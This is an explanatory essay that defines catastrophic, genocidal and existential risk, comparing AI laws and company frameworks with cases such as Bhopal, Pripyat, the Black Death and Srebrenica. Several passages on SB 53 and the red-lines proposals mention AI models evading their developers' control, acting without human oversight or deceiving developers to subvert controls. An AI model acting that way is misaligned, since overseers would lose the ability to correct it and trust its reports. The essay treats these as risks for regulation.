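# Catastrophic, Genocidal and Existential Risk: Three Kinds of Unacceptable AI Risk, with Nuclear Weapons as the Reference Case

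## The three categories and what "unacceptable" means

A catastrophic risk could destroy a community, a genocidal risk could destroy a people, and an existential risk could destroy humanity as a whole. Writers on nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI) use these words, or similar ones, for dangers they think are too large to accept, however much good the technology might do.

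| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | A risk that could overturn a community | An ageing dam above a valley town could give way and drown most of the inhabitants in one night. |
| Genocidal risk | A risk that could destroy a specific ethnic, religious or linguistic group, wholly or in substantial part | An army that holds lists of a religious minority's members could kill them village by village. |
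| Existential risk | A risk of human extinction or, on wider definitions, of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects | An engineered virus could spread everywhere before anyone fell ill, and then kill everyone. |

These are working definitions, and other authors draw the boundaries elsewhere. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by severity into individual and local, catastrophic, and existential, with no separate category for the destruction of a people. It also sets a much higher threshold for "catastrophic", at roughly a tenth of the world's population, so the drowned valley would count as local.

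### Hazard, risk and event

A hazard is a thing or a condition that can do harm, such as the water behind the dam, a pathogen in a laboratory freezer or a warhead in its silo. A risk is the possibility that the hazard actually does the harm, and it has two parts: how probable the harm is and how severe it would be. Engineers and insurers often multiply the two:

expected loss = probability × severity

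Suppose the dam has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in any year and would kill 5,000 people. The expected loss is five deaths a year. A bad road junction that reliably kills five people a year has the same expected loss, but it is a different problem. Over a century, the junction kills 500 people, while the dam has about a nine-in-ten chance of killing nobody and a one-in-ten chance of destroying the town.

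The three categories classify risks by severity alone. A risk is existential because of what it could destroy, whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten million. Careful surveys ask about severity and probability separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on both. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, and false information. Since false information is on that list with weapons, the experts presumably counted more than deaths as severe harm, which is one reason to define the terms before comparing rankings.

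The event is the harm itself, such as a flood, a massacre or an extinction. The risk exists beforehand, even if the event never happens. Someone who plays Russian roulette once and survives still took a one-in-six risk of death.

With smaller harms this matters less, because events accumulate and people learn from them. Grey and Segerie point to the AI Incident Database, a public register of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, an account of an expert workshop held in December 2025, says that incidents provide evidence that a risk has become real and can help governments see where new limits are needed. After an extinction, nobody would be left to revise the rules. Grey and Segerie conclude that existential risks demand prevention, since learning from failure is impossible by definition. The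 only evidence available is near misses, smaller accidents of a similar kind, and argument.

### Scope, severity and recoverability

How severe a risk is depends partly on its scope, meaning who suffers: a community, a group or all of humanity. It also depends on severity in a narrower sense, meaning how badly those people suffer, up to their destruction. Grey and Segerie reprint a grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that plots scope against severity. Scope runs from personal through local and global to effects on many or nearly all generations, and severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing.

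The grid also shows why someone might want a category between the catastrophic and the existential. Bostrom's "local" scope covers "some geographical region or a distinct group", so the drowned valley and the exterminated people fall in the same cell, local and crushing. That is right for anyone who counts only deaths, but someone who thinks the end of a people is a further loss, beyond the deaths of its members, cannot record that loss in the grid.

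Recoverability is whether what was lost can be restored, and by whom. If the dam breaks, survivors, relatives and the state can build another town. After the destruction of a people, outsiders can restore the temples and print the dictionaries, but only surviving members can provide native speakers and a next generation, if enough of them are left. After extinction, no one is left to restore anything.

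Grey and Segerie distinguish between catastrophic risks, after which humanity recovers, and existential risks, after which it never regains its full potential. Adding a genocidal category requires a small refinement, because a people can be gone forever while the rest of humanity carries on. A loss is therefore existential only if it is permanent and falls on humanity as a whole.

### What it means to overturn a community

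"Overturn" is the loosest word in the definitions. It could mean that a large part of the community dies, or that people survive but have to leave. Few residents of Pripyat, the town beside the Chernobyl nuclear plant, died in the 1986 accident, but the town ended because the Soviet authorities moved everyone out and never resettled it. "Overturn" could also mean that the inhabitants stay but lose the courts, council, schools and other institutions through which they ran their common life.

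An event counts as a catastrophe here only if so many people die or flee that those who remain cannot carry on the community. The collapse of institutions counts only if it causes death or flight on that scale. The definition is this narrow because catastrophic risks are classed as unacceptable. If the collapse of institutions were enough, every revolution would be a catastrophe, and a rule against running catastrophic risks would forbid a good deal of political change, some of it badly needed.

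Grey and Segerie include among the catastrophic risks of AI authoritarian surveillance of hundreds of millions of people and the failure of democracies under sustained disinformation. Under the narrower meaning used here, neither is catastrophic until people die or flee. An irremovable tyranny over the whole world would still count as existential, because humanity would permanently lose its prospects. A bloodless tyranny over one province would not fit any of the three categories, though a reader may reasonably think that it should.

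### Unacceptable in European law

People who call an AI risk "unacceptable" can mean different things, and the most official meaning, which comes from European Union law, has little to do with mass death. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sorted AI systems into those that pose unacceptable risks, high risks, and low or minimal risks. The unacceptable class became the practices that Article 5 of the Act bans.

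Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Germany's regulator explains them with examples in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*:

- manipulation or deception that causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, such as a chatbot that promotes self-harm;
- the exploitation of vulnerable people, such as a toy that urges children into dangerous challenges;
- social scoring, in which a score built on behaviour or personal traits leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
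- the prediction of crimes by a person from profiling or personality traits alone;
- the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases;
- the inference of emotions at work or in schools;
- biometric categorisation that deduces such things as ethnicity, religious belief or sexual orientation;
- live facial recognition and similar remote identification by police in public places.

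Some of these practices can get people hurt or killed, but the victims are individuals, and no ban depends on their number. Lawmakers justified the bans in *Recital 28* of the Act's preamble, published by the European Commission, on the grounds that such practices go against the Union's values, including human dignity and democracy, and against fundamental rights such as privacy and protection from discrimination.

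The bans also have exceptions. Employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live identification in narrowly defined situations where it is strictly necessary for a substantial public interest. According to Bundesnetzagentur, the rationale is that the benefits of such use then outweigh the risks to fundamental rights. So lawmakers weighed benefits against risks even for uses in the class they had labelled unacceptable.

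A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that a provider breaks the rule by selling a system for producing such material, or by selling one that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly produces it. According to the note, the ability to produce such material is not enough on its own to put a system under the ban. Safeguards are adequate if they prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This is a familiar way to regulate products, and it allows some remaining risk.

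A company that breaches the new bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Yet a year after the first eight bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

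None of the ten banned practices covers a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The Act classes very large harms from general-purpose AI models as "systemic risk", for which it imposes duties on developers instead of a ban, so "unacceptable" in the Act does not mean "most destructive".

### Red lines

Campaigners use "unacceptable" more widely. In September 2025, ahead of the United Nations General Assembly, The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, helped to launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The campaign asked governments to coordinate on enforceable red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that governments should forbid outright. On 4 December 2025, The Future Society brought together 76 experts from 16 countries at the Athens Roundtable conference in London to discuss which risks nobody should ever permit.

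Their discussions produced seven domains: manipulation, psychological exploitation and the safety of children; loss of control over AI systems; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber capabilities; autonomous control of critical infrastructure; autonomous weapons and military escalation; and human rights and justice. The specific red lines within these domains had notable support among participants, but not full consensus.

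The list includes both a proposal to prohibit any AI system that can launch a nuclear weapon on its own and a proposal to stop AI from deciding criminal sentences. A nuclear war started by a machine could kill many millions of people. Sentencing by machine wrongs one defendant at a time, perhaps gravely, and a higher court may be able to put it right. The Future Society gives "large-scale, irreversible societal harms" as the ground for calling some uses of AI globally unacceptable, which fits the nuclear case much better than the courtroom. The courtroom proposal has a good ground of its own in due process and human dignity, which is the ground used in Europe.

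*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the word "intolerable" to the same mixture of risks. Its eight categories include weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human oversight, but also toxicity and discrimination.

Red lines also differ from the three risk categories in that they prohibit conduct, while the categories classify losses. Some participants at the Athens Roundtable wanted an outright ban on AI systems that update their own internal parameters while in operation. A developer could violate that ban without harming anyone. The ban would aim to keep a hazard from arising, at a stage when people can still check compliance. The participants admitted that any threshold for self-improvement would be somewhat arbitrary, because developers already use AI to improve AI. To judge whether a red line is a good one, we therefore first have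 to judge which losses it guards against and how much it lowers their probability.

None of these lists has a separate entry for the destruction of an ethnic, religious or linguistic group. The closest items are the European ban on deducing ethnicity or belief from biometric data, and the Athens participants' concerns about biochemical attacks on "targeted populations" and political surveillance of groups.

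### Ruled out by the size of the loss

For the three categories, "unacceptable" has a stricter sense than either of these. A risk is unacceptable in this sense if the possible loss is so great that nobody may take the risk, whatever benefit they expect. The town council that built the dam may have weighed irrigation and electricity against an expected loss of five lives a year and decided the dam was worth building. Someone who holds the strict view objects to weighing benefits against expected deaths at all when the town could be destroyed.

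The dam example shows an obvious difficulty with the view as stated. People live below dams, and most of them would call the risk acceptable. They may think the chance of failure is too small to count, in which case the view needs a threshold below which a probability no longer matters. *Affirmative safety* (2024) gives one in 100,000 as an illustrative threshold for a widespread loss of control over AI. Or the residents may think that a community, unlike a people or the human race, can be put at risk for a good enough reason.

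The definitions are not enough to decide between these answers, because they only sort risks by what could be lost. A person can accept them in full and still deny that any of the three kinds of risk is forbidden at every probability. Calling a risk "unacceptable" is a verdict that needs its own argument, and that argument may be much stronger for one category than for another.

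## Catastrophic risk: how much harm, and to whom

Most legislators, AI companies and academics who define "catastrophic" count deaths, injuries or dollars, and they rarely mention communities. Their minimum thresholds range from 51 injured people to a tenth of humanity, about 830 million people in 2026. Two people who agree that a risk is catastrophic may have in mind losses that differ by a factor of more than ten million.

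### From fifty people to a tenth of humanity

In the introduction to their collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković used the term for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, and admitted that it had no sharp definition. A disaster that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, would not count. One that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses would, even if some part of the world escaped. They left the definition vague for disasters between those two sizes.

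Which events meet the convention that a catastrophe involves a tenth of humanity depends on what must happen to that tenth. Grey and Segerie speak of people "affected", not killed. One of their historical examples, the influenza pandemic of 1918, killed 50 to 100 million people, or about 3% to 6% of the world's population, so it qualifies only if people who fell ill and recovered also count. Another is a cyberattack that cripples one nation's financial system. Only India and China each have more than a tenth of the world's people, so an attack on any other country would fall short unless the damage spread abroad.

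The U.S. Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic and existential risk without numbers. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk is the potential for human extinction. The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on such risks every ten years, and a verbal definition may be enough for that purpose. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) used the same two terms in an assessment they wrote under the Act for the research organisation RAND. In a chart that Grey and Segerie reprint, they compared the threats qualitatively, as ovals of different sizes and positions.

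State legislators, who wanted to impose duties on companies, did use numbers. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) is a law for developers of the largest AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be of one of three kinds:

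- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Harm can meet the law's threshold for catastrophic risk even if nobody dies. Serious injuries to fifty-one people would be enough, and so would a billion-dollar theft in which nobody was hurt. A hundred separate incidents with ten deaths each would not qualify, because the law adds up harm only within a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property.

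California chose the figure of 50 people late; an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the figure as 100. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's final definition and also excludes share prices. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

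OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, covers risks that include any risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property loss from a single incident. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy, covers "severe harm", which starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the term "catastrophic risk" for the risk of economic losses on the same scale, or of severe harm to or the death of "many individuals". The April 2025 revision replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" and "many" with "thousands".

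Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) sets no general numerical threshold for catastrophic harm. In a footnote, the company says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms of advanced AI, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. It addresses California's definition in separate documents. For new chemical and biological weapons, the policy does give a benchmark of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Officially reported deaths from COVID-19 total about seven million, and estimates based on excess deaths are much higher.

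The table sets these definitions beside the community-based one. Where a definition has both a human and a financial threshold, either is enough.

| Definition | Who suffers | Minimum deaths | Minimum money | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), global catastrophe | Humanity at large | 10 million is enough, 10,000 is not | $10 trillion is enough, $10 billion is not | Global, though some regions may escape |
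| Grey and Segerie, catastrophic risk | About 10% of the world's population, "affected" | None | None | Geographically widespread |
| U.S. Code, global catastrophic risk | Human civilization | None | None | Global |
| State of California, SB 53 | Any people or owners of property | None; more than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | One incident |
| New York State Legislature, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | One incident |
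| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Any people or owners of property | More than 50 | $1 billion in property | One incident |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" | Any people, or the economy | None; thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified |
| Anthropic, catastrophic risk | Humanity or global systems | None | None | Global, judging by its examples |
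| Community-based definition | A community | None; so many dead or gone that the rest cannot carry on | None | One community or more |

The level of one million deaths that experts used in the three-round survey of AI risks falls in the range Bostrom and Ćirković left vague.

### The same 2,000 deaths in a town and in a city

Suppose an accident kills 2,000 people, all from a town of 2,500. Four in five inhabitants are dead and 500 are left. Assume for simplicity that the deaths were random. If the town had three doctors, there is about an even chance that all three are dead. A survivor who had four close relatives in the town has a one-in-625 chance that all four are alive, so on average fewer than one of the 500 survivors still has four living relatives there. The school has lost most of its pupils and teachers, and the shops have lost most of their customers. Even people who could stay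 have strong reasons to leave, and each departure makes life harder for those who remain, so the town will probably not survive.

In a city of ten million, the same 2,000 deaths are one inhabitant in 5,000. At an ordinary death rate of eight per thousand a year, about 220 people die in such a city every day, so the accident adds roughly nine days' worth of deaths. Someone who knows 150 people in the city has about a 3% chance of having lost one of them. The city will mourn and hold an inquiry, but it will keep functioning.

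Californian legislators would put both accidents far above their threshold, if an AI model had contributed in one of the listed ways. Bostrom and Ćirković would put both below theirs. Any fixed count gives the same answer for the town and the city, because the number of dead is the same. The community-based definition gives different answers because it depends on a proportion:

share lost = (deaths + lasting departures) ÷ population before the event

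No fixed share of deaths marks the point of collapse. A town might survive losing half its people if neighbours send help, but fail after losing a tenth if the dead include everyone who could run the only mine. The definition depends on whether the remaining people can carry on, and the share lost is the best single indicator of that.

Congress has also used a relative test. The 2022 Act also defines a "catastrophic incident" as a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption in an area. This may include an incident that rapidly exceeds the resources of local authorities and businesses. Three hundred badly burned patients could exceed a rural county's resources in an hour, while a large city might find beds for them. The Act's test is easier to meet than the community-based one, because a county can need outside help for a month and then go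 on as before.

A relative definition can count a small disaster as catastrophic and exclude a much worse one. An avalanche that kills all 40 inhabitants of a hamlet overturns a community, while an earthquake that kills 20,000 people in a huge city may not. We could require a minimum size, say a thousand people, but the definition would then depend on an arbitrary number, and the people of the hamlet would have lost no less. It seems better to use "catastrophic" for one kind of loss, the end of a community's shared life, and to measure the death toll separately, so that the earthquake can still count as much worse.

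### Bhopal, Pripyat and the Black Death

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal leaked about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, over the crowded districts around it. The gas injured more than half a million people. The state government later attributed 3,787 deaths to it, and other estimates are several times higher. But Bhopal had about 850,000 inhabitants, so even 15,000 deaths would have been less than 2% of them. Many people fled, but most returned, and the city has since roughly doubled in size. By the community-based definition, the leak did not overturn Bhopal as a city.

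The answer is less clear for the poor settlements just outside the plant, which lost a much larger share of their people. Whether they count as separate communities depends on how much of their common life they shared with the rest of the city. If they do count, they came far closer to ending than Bhopal did, but people went on living there, many with damaged lungs and eyes. So the definition probably excludes what many people regard as the worst industrial disaster in history, which is a real weakness. The distinction between a risk and an event helps a little. The plant had more of the chemical in another tank, and a larger leak could have emptied the nearest settlements permanently, so its owners were running a catastrophic risk even if the actual leak was not a catastrophe in this sense.

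Pripyat is almost the reverse. The explosion at Chernobyl killed two workers at once, and 28 more workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. That is fewer than 50 deaths, but doctors diagnosed radiation sickness in 134 people, and counting those injuries would put the accident above a threshold like California's. Under the community-based definition, the accident qualifies without a count of deaths or injuries, because it ended the town, whose roughly 49,000 people the authorities evacuated by bus the day after the explosion.

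It is harder to say whether the community recovered. The Soviet government built a new town, Slavutych, for the plant's staff and their families, and the first of them moved in about two years later. Some former neighbours lived near each other again, but many others had scattered to Kyiv and elsewhere. Although the government had replaced the housing and jobs, the community recovered only in part and in another place. Hiroshima, which its people rebuilt on the same site after 1945, recovered more fully.

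Pripyat also raises a difficulty about cause. The evacuation protected the inhabitants from radiation, but it also ended the town. The loss still belongs to the accident, which left no safe way to stay. But sometimes officials empty a place that was safe. In 1965, the city of Liverpool flooded the Welsh village of Capel Celyn to make a reservoir. Nobody drowned, because the inhabitants had already been forced to leave. If forced departure counts at Pripyat, it should count at Capel Celyn, and then a rule against overturning communities would forbid such reservoirs however many people need the water. Many in Wales thought at the time that this one should have been forbidden. Others will take the case as evidence that a large enough benefit can outweigh the end of a small community if nobody dies.

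The Black Death tests the definition at the largest scale. Between 1347 and 1351, the plague killed roughly a quarter to a half of Europe's population, perhaps a tenth of all the people then alive. Europe still had kings, bishops, universities and markets afterward. Florence lost about half its people and took centuries to regain its former size, but the republic survived. Some villages did not. Tax collectors reported that nobody had lived at Tilgarsley in Oxfordshire since 1350. English villages that emptied later mostly did so over several generations, as survivors moved to better land or landlords turned fields over to sheep.

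The plague was strictly a catastrophe for Tilgarsley but not for Florence, even though far more people died in Florence. As with the avalanche and the earthquake, this is a good reason never to report the number of communities overturned without the number of people killed. If cities could lose half their people and carry on, an estimate that a disaster would kill a third of a population is not by itself evidence that the population's common life would collapse. A modern city might be more fragile than medieval Florence because it depends on electricity, imported food and specialists in a way that Florence did not, but it also has much more help to call on.

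### The case for a low threshold, and against it

California's legislators had a practical reason to start at 50 people. They wrote in the law's findings that timely reports let the government monitor and respond if dangerous capabilities emerge, so the duties begin before anyone is hurt. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and must normally send the state a summary every three months of their assessments of risks from models they use internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 72 hours under New York's version. Even if no one is injured, they must report when a model deceives them to subvert their controls in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

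A high threshold would still allow early action, because duties attach to risks. Nobody would have to wait for ten million deaths before acting on the risk of them. But developers could leave out of their assessments any weapon they expected to kill only thousands. Regulators would also hear less about smaller accidents, which are the ones people can still learn from.

The other advantage of a low number is that courts can use it. A judge can count 51 injured people, but it is hard to imagine a trial over whether something had set back human civilization. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the law replaces voluntary commitments with concrete duties backed by penalties. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation, for instance when a large developer fails to report an incident or to follow its own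 published framework.

This advantage is smaller than it looks, because before an accident there are no victims to count. The court would have to decide whether the risk was "foreseeable and material", and experts will disagree about that. With a numerical threshold, it is at least clear what they disagree about. The community-based definition would be harder to apply. The owner of a dam knows which town lies below it, but the developer of an AI model used in every country cannot know whether the victims of an attack would live in one village or be spread across a city of ten million. For such a general technology, an absolute count is probably the only threshold a company can apply in advance.

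The main argument against a low threshold is that it weakens the word "catastrophic". If a billion-dollar theft and a nuclear war are both catastrophic risks, a reader who learns that a company has found a catastrophic risk knows very little about its scale. People who often hear the word applied to losses that a large insurer could cover may stop paying attention to it. OpenAI gave a related reason for the high bar in its policy, which was to ensure that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size.

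Defenders of the low threshold can answer that "catastrophic risk" is a technical term in these laws, just as "person" can legally include a company, and that lawyers use such terms without confusion. The Californian law also lets developers set several tiers of threshold, so a company can treat a risk of 60 injuries differently from a risk of a pandemic. Anthropic uses the ordinary meaning in its own policy and handles the legal one elsewhere.

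But even some specialists seem to understand "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense. The law counts serious injuries as well as deaths, yet the opening summary of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis mentions only "more than 50 deaths", although the full definition appears on the next page. Brookings and OpenAI also mention only deaths. They may all have been keeping it brief, or "catastrophic" may make people think of deaths rather than injuries, in which case the legal term is already misleading some readers.

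A low threshold is easier to defend when it has few legal consequences. The Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch", and the law sets no limit on how much catastrophic risk a developer may run, so long as the developer assesses and discloses it. A threshold of 50 people would be far too low for a ban, because every airline, every large ferry company and many chemical plants run a foreseeable risk of killing more than that in one accident. Anyone who wants to forbid catastrophic risks whatever the benefit must mean a much greater loss.

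## Genocidal risk: the destruction of a group

When the Soviet authorities emptied Pripyat, they ended a town, but the peoples its inhabitants belonged to carried on elsewhere. A people can also disappear while other people still fill all the towns it lived in. The deliberate destruction of a people is called "genocide". Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer who had fled to the United States, invented the word during the Second World War and used it much more broadly than the law does today.

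### Lemkin's idea

Lemkin (1944), in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*, studied how Germany and its allies governed the countries they had conquered. He made the word "genocide" from the Greek *genos*, a race or tribe, and the Latin *cide*, killing. By December 1944, several American newspapers had reported on the new word as a name for the Nazi policy of annihilating Europe's Jews, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's page *The Crime Now Has a Name*.

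Lemkin generally used "genocide" to mean a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a national group's life, with the aim of annihilating the group. He did not think it had to involve mass killing. An occupier with such a plan might close a people's courts, ban its language, ruin its businesses and suppress its churches, as well as kill its members. Lemkin's chapter, transcribed by the history site PHDN, covers eight fields in which occupiers practised genocide: political, social, cultural, economic, biological, physical, religious and moral. His later essay *Genocide a Modern Crime*, reprinted by Gariwo, compares the victims to plants that wither and die after a blight.

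The historian A. Dirk Moses, in *The Holocaust, Genocide, and the Origins of the Commensurability Problem*, argues that Lemkin made the concept so broad for political reasons, because he wanted it to cover what the Germans did to Jews and to their other victims. The Germans tried to kill every Jew they could reach, whereas in Poland they murdered much of the educated class, shut the universities and put many of the remaining Poles to forced labour.

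### The crime in the 1948 Convention

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide on 9 December 1948. It entered into force on 12 January 1951, after twenty states had ratified it, as the lawyer William Schabas notes in *Convention for the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*. Article II lists five acts:

- killing members of the group;
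- causing them serious bodily or mental harm, which can include torture and rape;
- imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, for example by starving it or marching it into a desert;
- preventing births within the group, for example by forced sterilisation;
- forcibly transferring the group's children to another group.

Only the first of these always involves a death. A state that took away all of a people's children and raised them as members of the majority could end that people within a lifetime without killing anyone.

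An act on the list is genocide only if the person who commits it intends to destroy a protected group, in whole or in part, "as such". Lawyers call this specific intent, because it is additional to the intent to commit the act itself. A murderer who commits genocide intends to kill the victim as a step towards destroying the victim's group. A general who bombs a port only to stop the ships does not have this intent, even if he knows that most of the dockers belong to one minority. Disputes over whether governments have committed genocide in Myanmar, Xinjiang and Gaza are largely about whether this intent existed.

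The phrase "in whole or in part" describes the perpetrator's intent, not the result. Someone who means to destroy an entire people but is stopped after the first village has still committed genocide. Article III of the Convention, which Rutgers AI Ethics Lab reprints in its index of human rights, also punishes conspiracy, direct and public incitement, attempts and complicity, so a broadcaster who calls on listeners to exterminate their neighbours can be guilty of incitement even if nobody obeys.

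The protected groups are national, ethnical, racial and religious. Early drafts also included political groups, but delegates removed them, partly because some governments feared losing their freedom to deal with rebels at home. This exclusion affected the verdicts in Cambodia, where roughly 1.7 million people died under the Khmer Rouge between 1975 and 1979. Most of the dead belonged to the Khmer majority, yet the court that tried the surviving leaders convicted them of genocide only against the Cham and Vietnamese minorities, and of crimes against humanity for the other deaths.

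### Why delegates left out cultural genocide

The UN Secretariat's first draft, on which Lemkin advised, was closer to his book. It covered physical, biological and cultural genocide. Cultural genocide included banning a group's language even in private conversation, systematically destroying its books and monuments, and exiling the people who represented its culture. A second draft kept cultural genocide as a separate article. In October 1948 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 25 to 16, with four abstentions, to remove it.

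Some opponents of the proposed article on cultural genocide thought it would make the Genocide Convention absurd. Denmark's delegate said it showed no sense of proportion to deal with gas chambers and the closing of libraries in the same convention. Others argued that the idea was too vague for criminal law, and that language and religion belonged in agreements on human rights and minorities. Many governments also had their own policies to protect. Sweden's delegate wondered whether his country could face the charge for having converted the Sami to Christianity, and Brazil's delegate feared that minorities would use the article to resist assimilation. Pakistan was among the states that wanted to keep the article. Its delegate said that for millions of people in the East, sacred books and shrines mattered more than life.

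The argument about human rights might have been a good one if anyone had acted on it. But on 10 December 1948, the day after it adopted the Genocide Convention, the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which also left out minorities. The Assembly had decided that the position of minorities was too complex and delicate for a uniform solution, as Bielefeldt and Wiener (2023) recount in *Declaration on the Rights of Persons Belonging to National or Ethnic, Religious and Linguistic Minorities*. A binding and general right of minorities to their own culture, religion and language came only with a covenant of 1966.

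The Convention kept one part of cultural genocide, the forcible transfer of children. Delegates restored it after a proposal from Greece, and it is now the fifth act the Convention lists. This is why some lawyers think the Convention may cover the residential schools in which Canada placed more than 150,000 indigenous children. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, however, called the policy "cultural genocide", a term with no legal force.

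Courts have kept to the narrow meaning. In 1996 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded from the drafting records that the Convention concerns a group's material destruction, by physical or biological means, and not the loss of its linguistic or cultural identity. Scholars have been less strict. *Fit for Purpose?* (Moses 2022) describes how the founders of genocide studies rediscovered Lemkin in the 1980s and took his *Axis Rule* as their founding document. A historian and a judge may therefore agree on all the facts of a case but disagree about whether it was genocide, because they define the word differently.

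### Linguistic groups, and risks instead of crimes

The definition of genocidal risk as a risk to an ethnic, religious or linguistic group is closest to the 1992 UN Declaration on minorities, whose title names national or ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities. It differs from both Lemkin's definition of genocide and the Convention's. It leaves out national and racial groups and adds linguistic ones.

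Adding linguistic groups usually makes little difference. In 1998 the international tribunal for Rwanda defined an ethnic group as one whose members share a common language or culture, so the law will usually protect a people with its own language anyway. The addition matters more for groups that share a language and little else. Deaf people who use the same sign language have their own schools, clubs and literature, but few courts would call them an ethnic group. Nazi doctors sterilised thousands of deaf people. If they had done so to end a signing community, the scheme would cover it but the Convention probably would not. Leaving out national groups could matter too, since the citizens of Switzerland, for instance, are one nation with four national languages and two main churches.

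The 1992 Declaration is weaker than the Convention in other respects. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote, and it does not bind states. It also does not define a minority, because states never agreed on a definition. Bielefeldt and Wiener quote a 1985 proposal that would have limited the term to citizens who are fewer than the majority, hold no dominant position and have a collective will to survive. The proposal failed to win consensus, and Turkey's delegation called the missing definition the text's major deficiency. A classification of risks does not need this definition, because majorities can also be destroyed. In Burundi in 1972, an army led by the Tutsi minority killed perhaps 100,000 or more of the Hutu majority, starting with the educated.

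The Declaration's first article usefully distinguishes the existence of minorities from their identity and requires states to protect both. A massacre attacks a group's existence, while a ban on its language attacks its identity even if every member survives. In 1948 the delegates criminalized only attacks on a group's existence.

The scheme also departs from the law by covering risks. A criminal court decides whether a defendant committed a crime and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, nearly always after people have died. A risk exists as soon as the destruction is possible, when there may be no defendant. The Convention partly covers this earlier period, because in Article I states promise to prevent genocide as well as punish it. The International Court of Justice held in 2007 that the duty to prevent begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that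 genocide will be committed. It found that Serbia had broken this duty over the massacre at Srebrenica, but did not find that it had committed the genocide itself.

### Srebrenica and the "substantial part"

Srebrenica also best shows how large a part of a group a perpetrator must intend to destroy for the crime to count as genocide. In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army captured this enclave in eastern Bosnia, which the UN had declared a safe area. Its soldiers killed 7,000 to 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys and removed the women, children and elderly. General Radislav Krstić commanded the army corps responsible for the area. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted him of genocide, and he appealed. The ICTY's appeal judgment is *Prosecutor v. Radislav Krstic* (2004).

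| | Number of people | Share of all Bosnian Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnian Muslims in Bosnia and Herzegovina, 1995 | about 1,400,000 | 100% |
| Those in Srebrenica | about 40,000 | 2.9% |
| Men and boys killed | about 7,500 | 0.5% |

The judges held that "in part" means a substantial part, large or important enough for its loss to affect the group as a whole. A court first considers the size of the part, both in absolute numbers and as a proportion of the group. It can then consider whether the part is emblematic of the whole group or essential to its survival, and how far the perpetrators' power extended, since they cannot realistically plan to destroy people they cannot reach. The organisers of the genocide in Rwanda, for example, did not seriously contemplate killing Tutsi beyond the country's borders.

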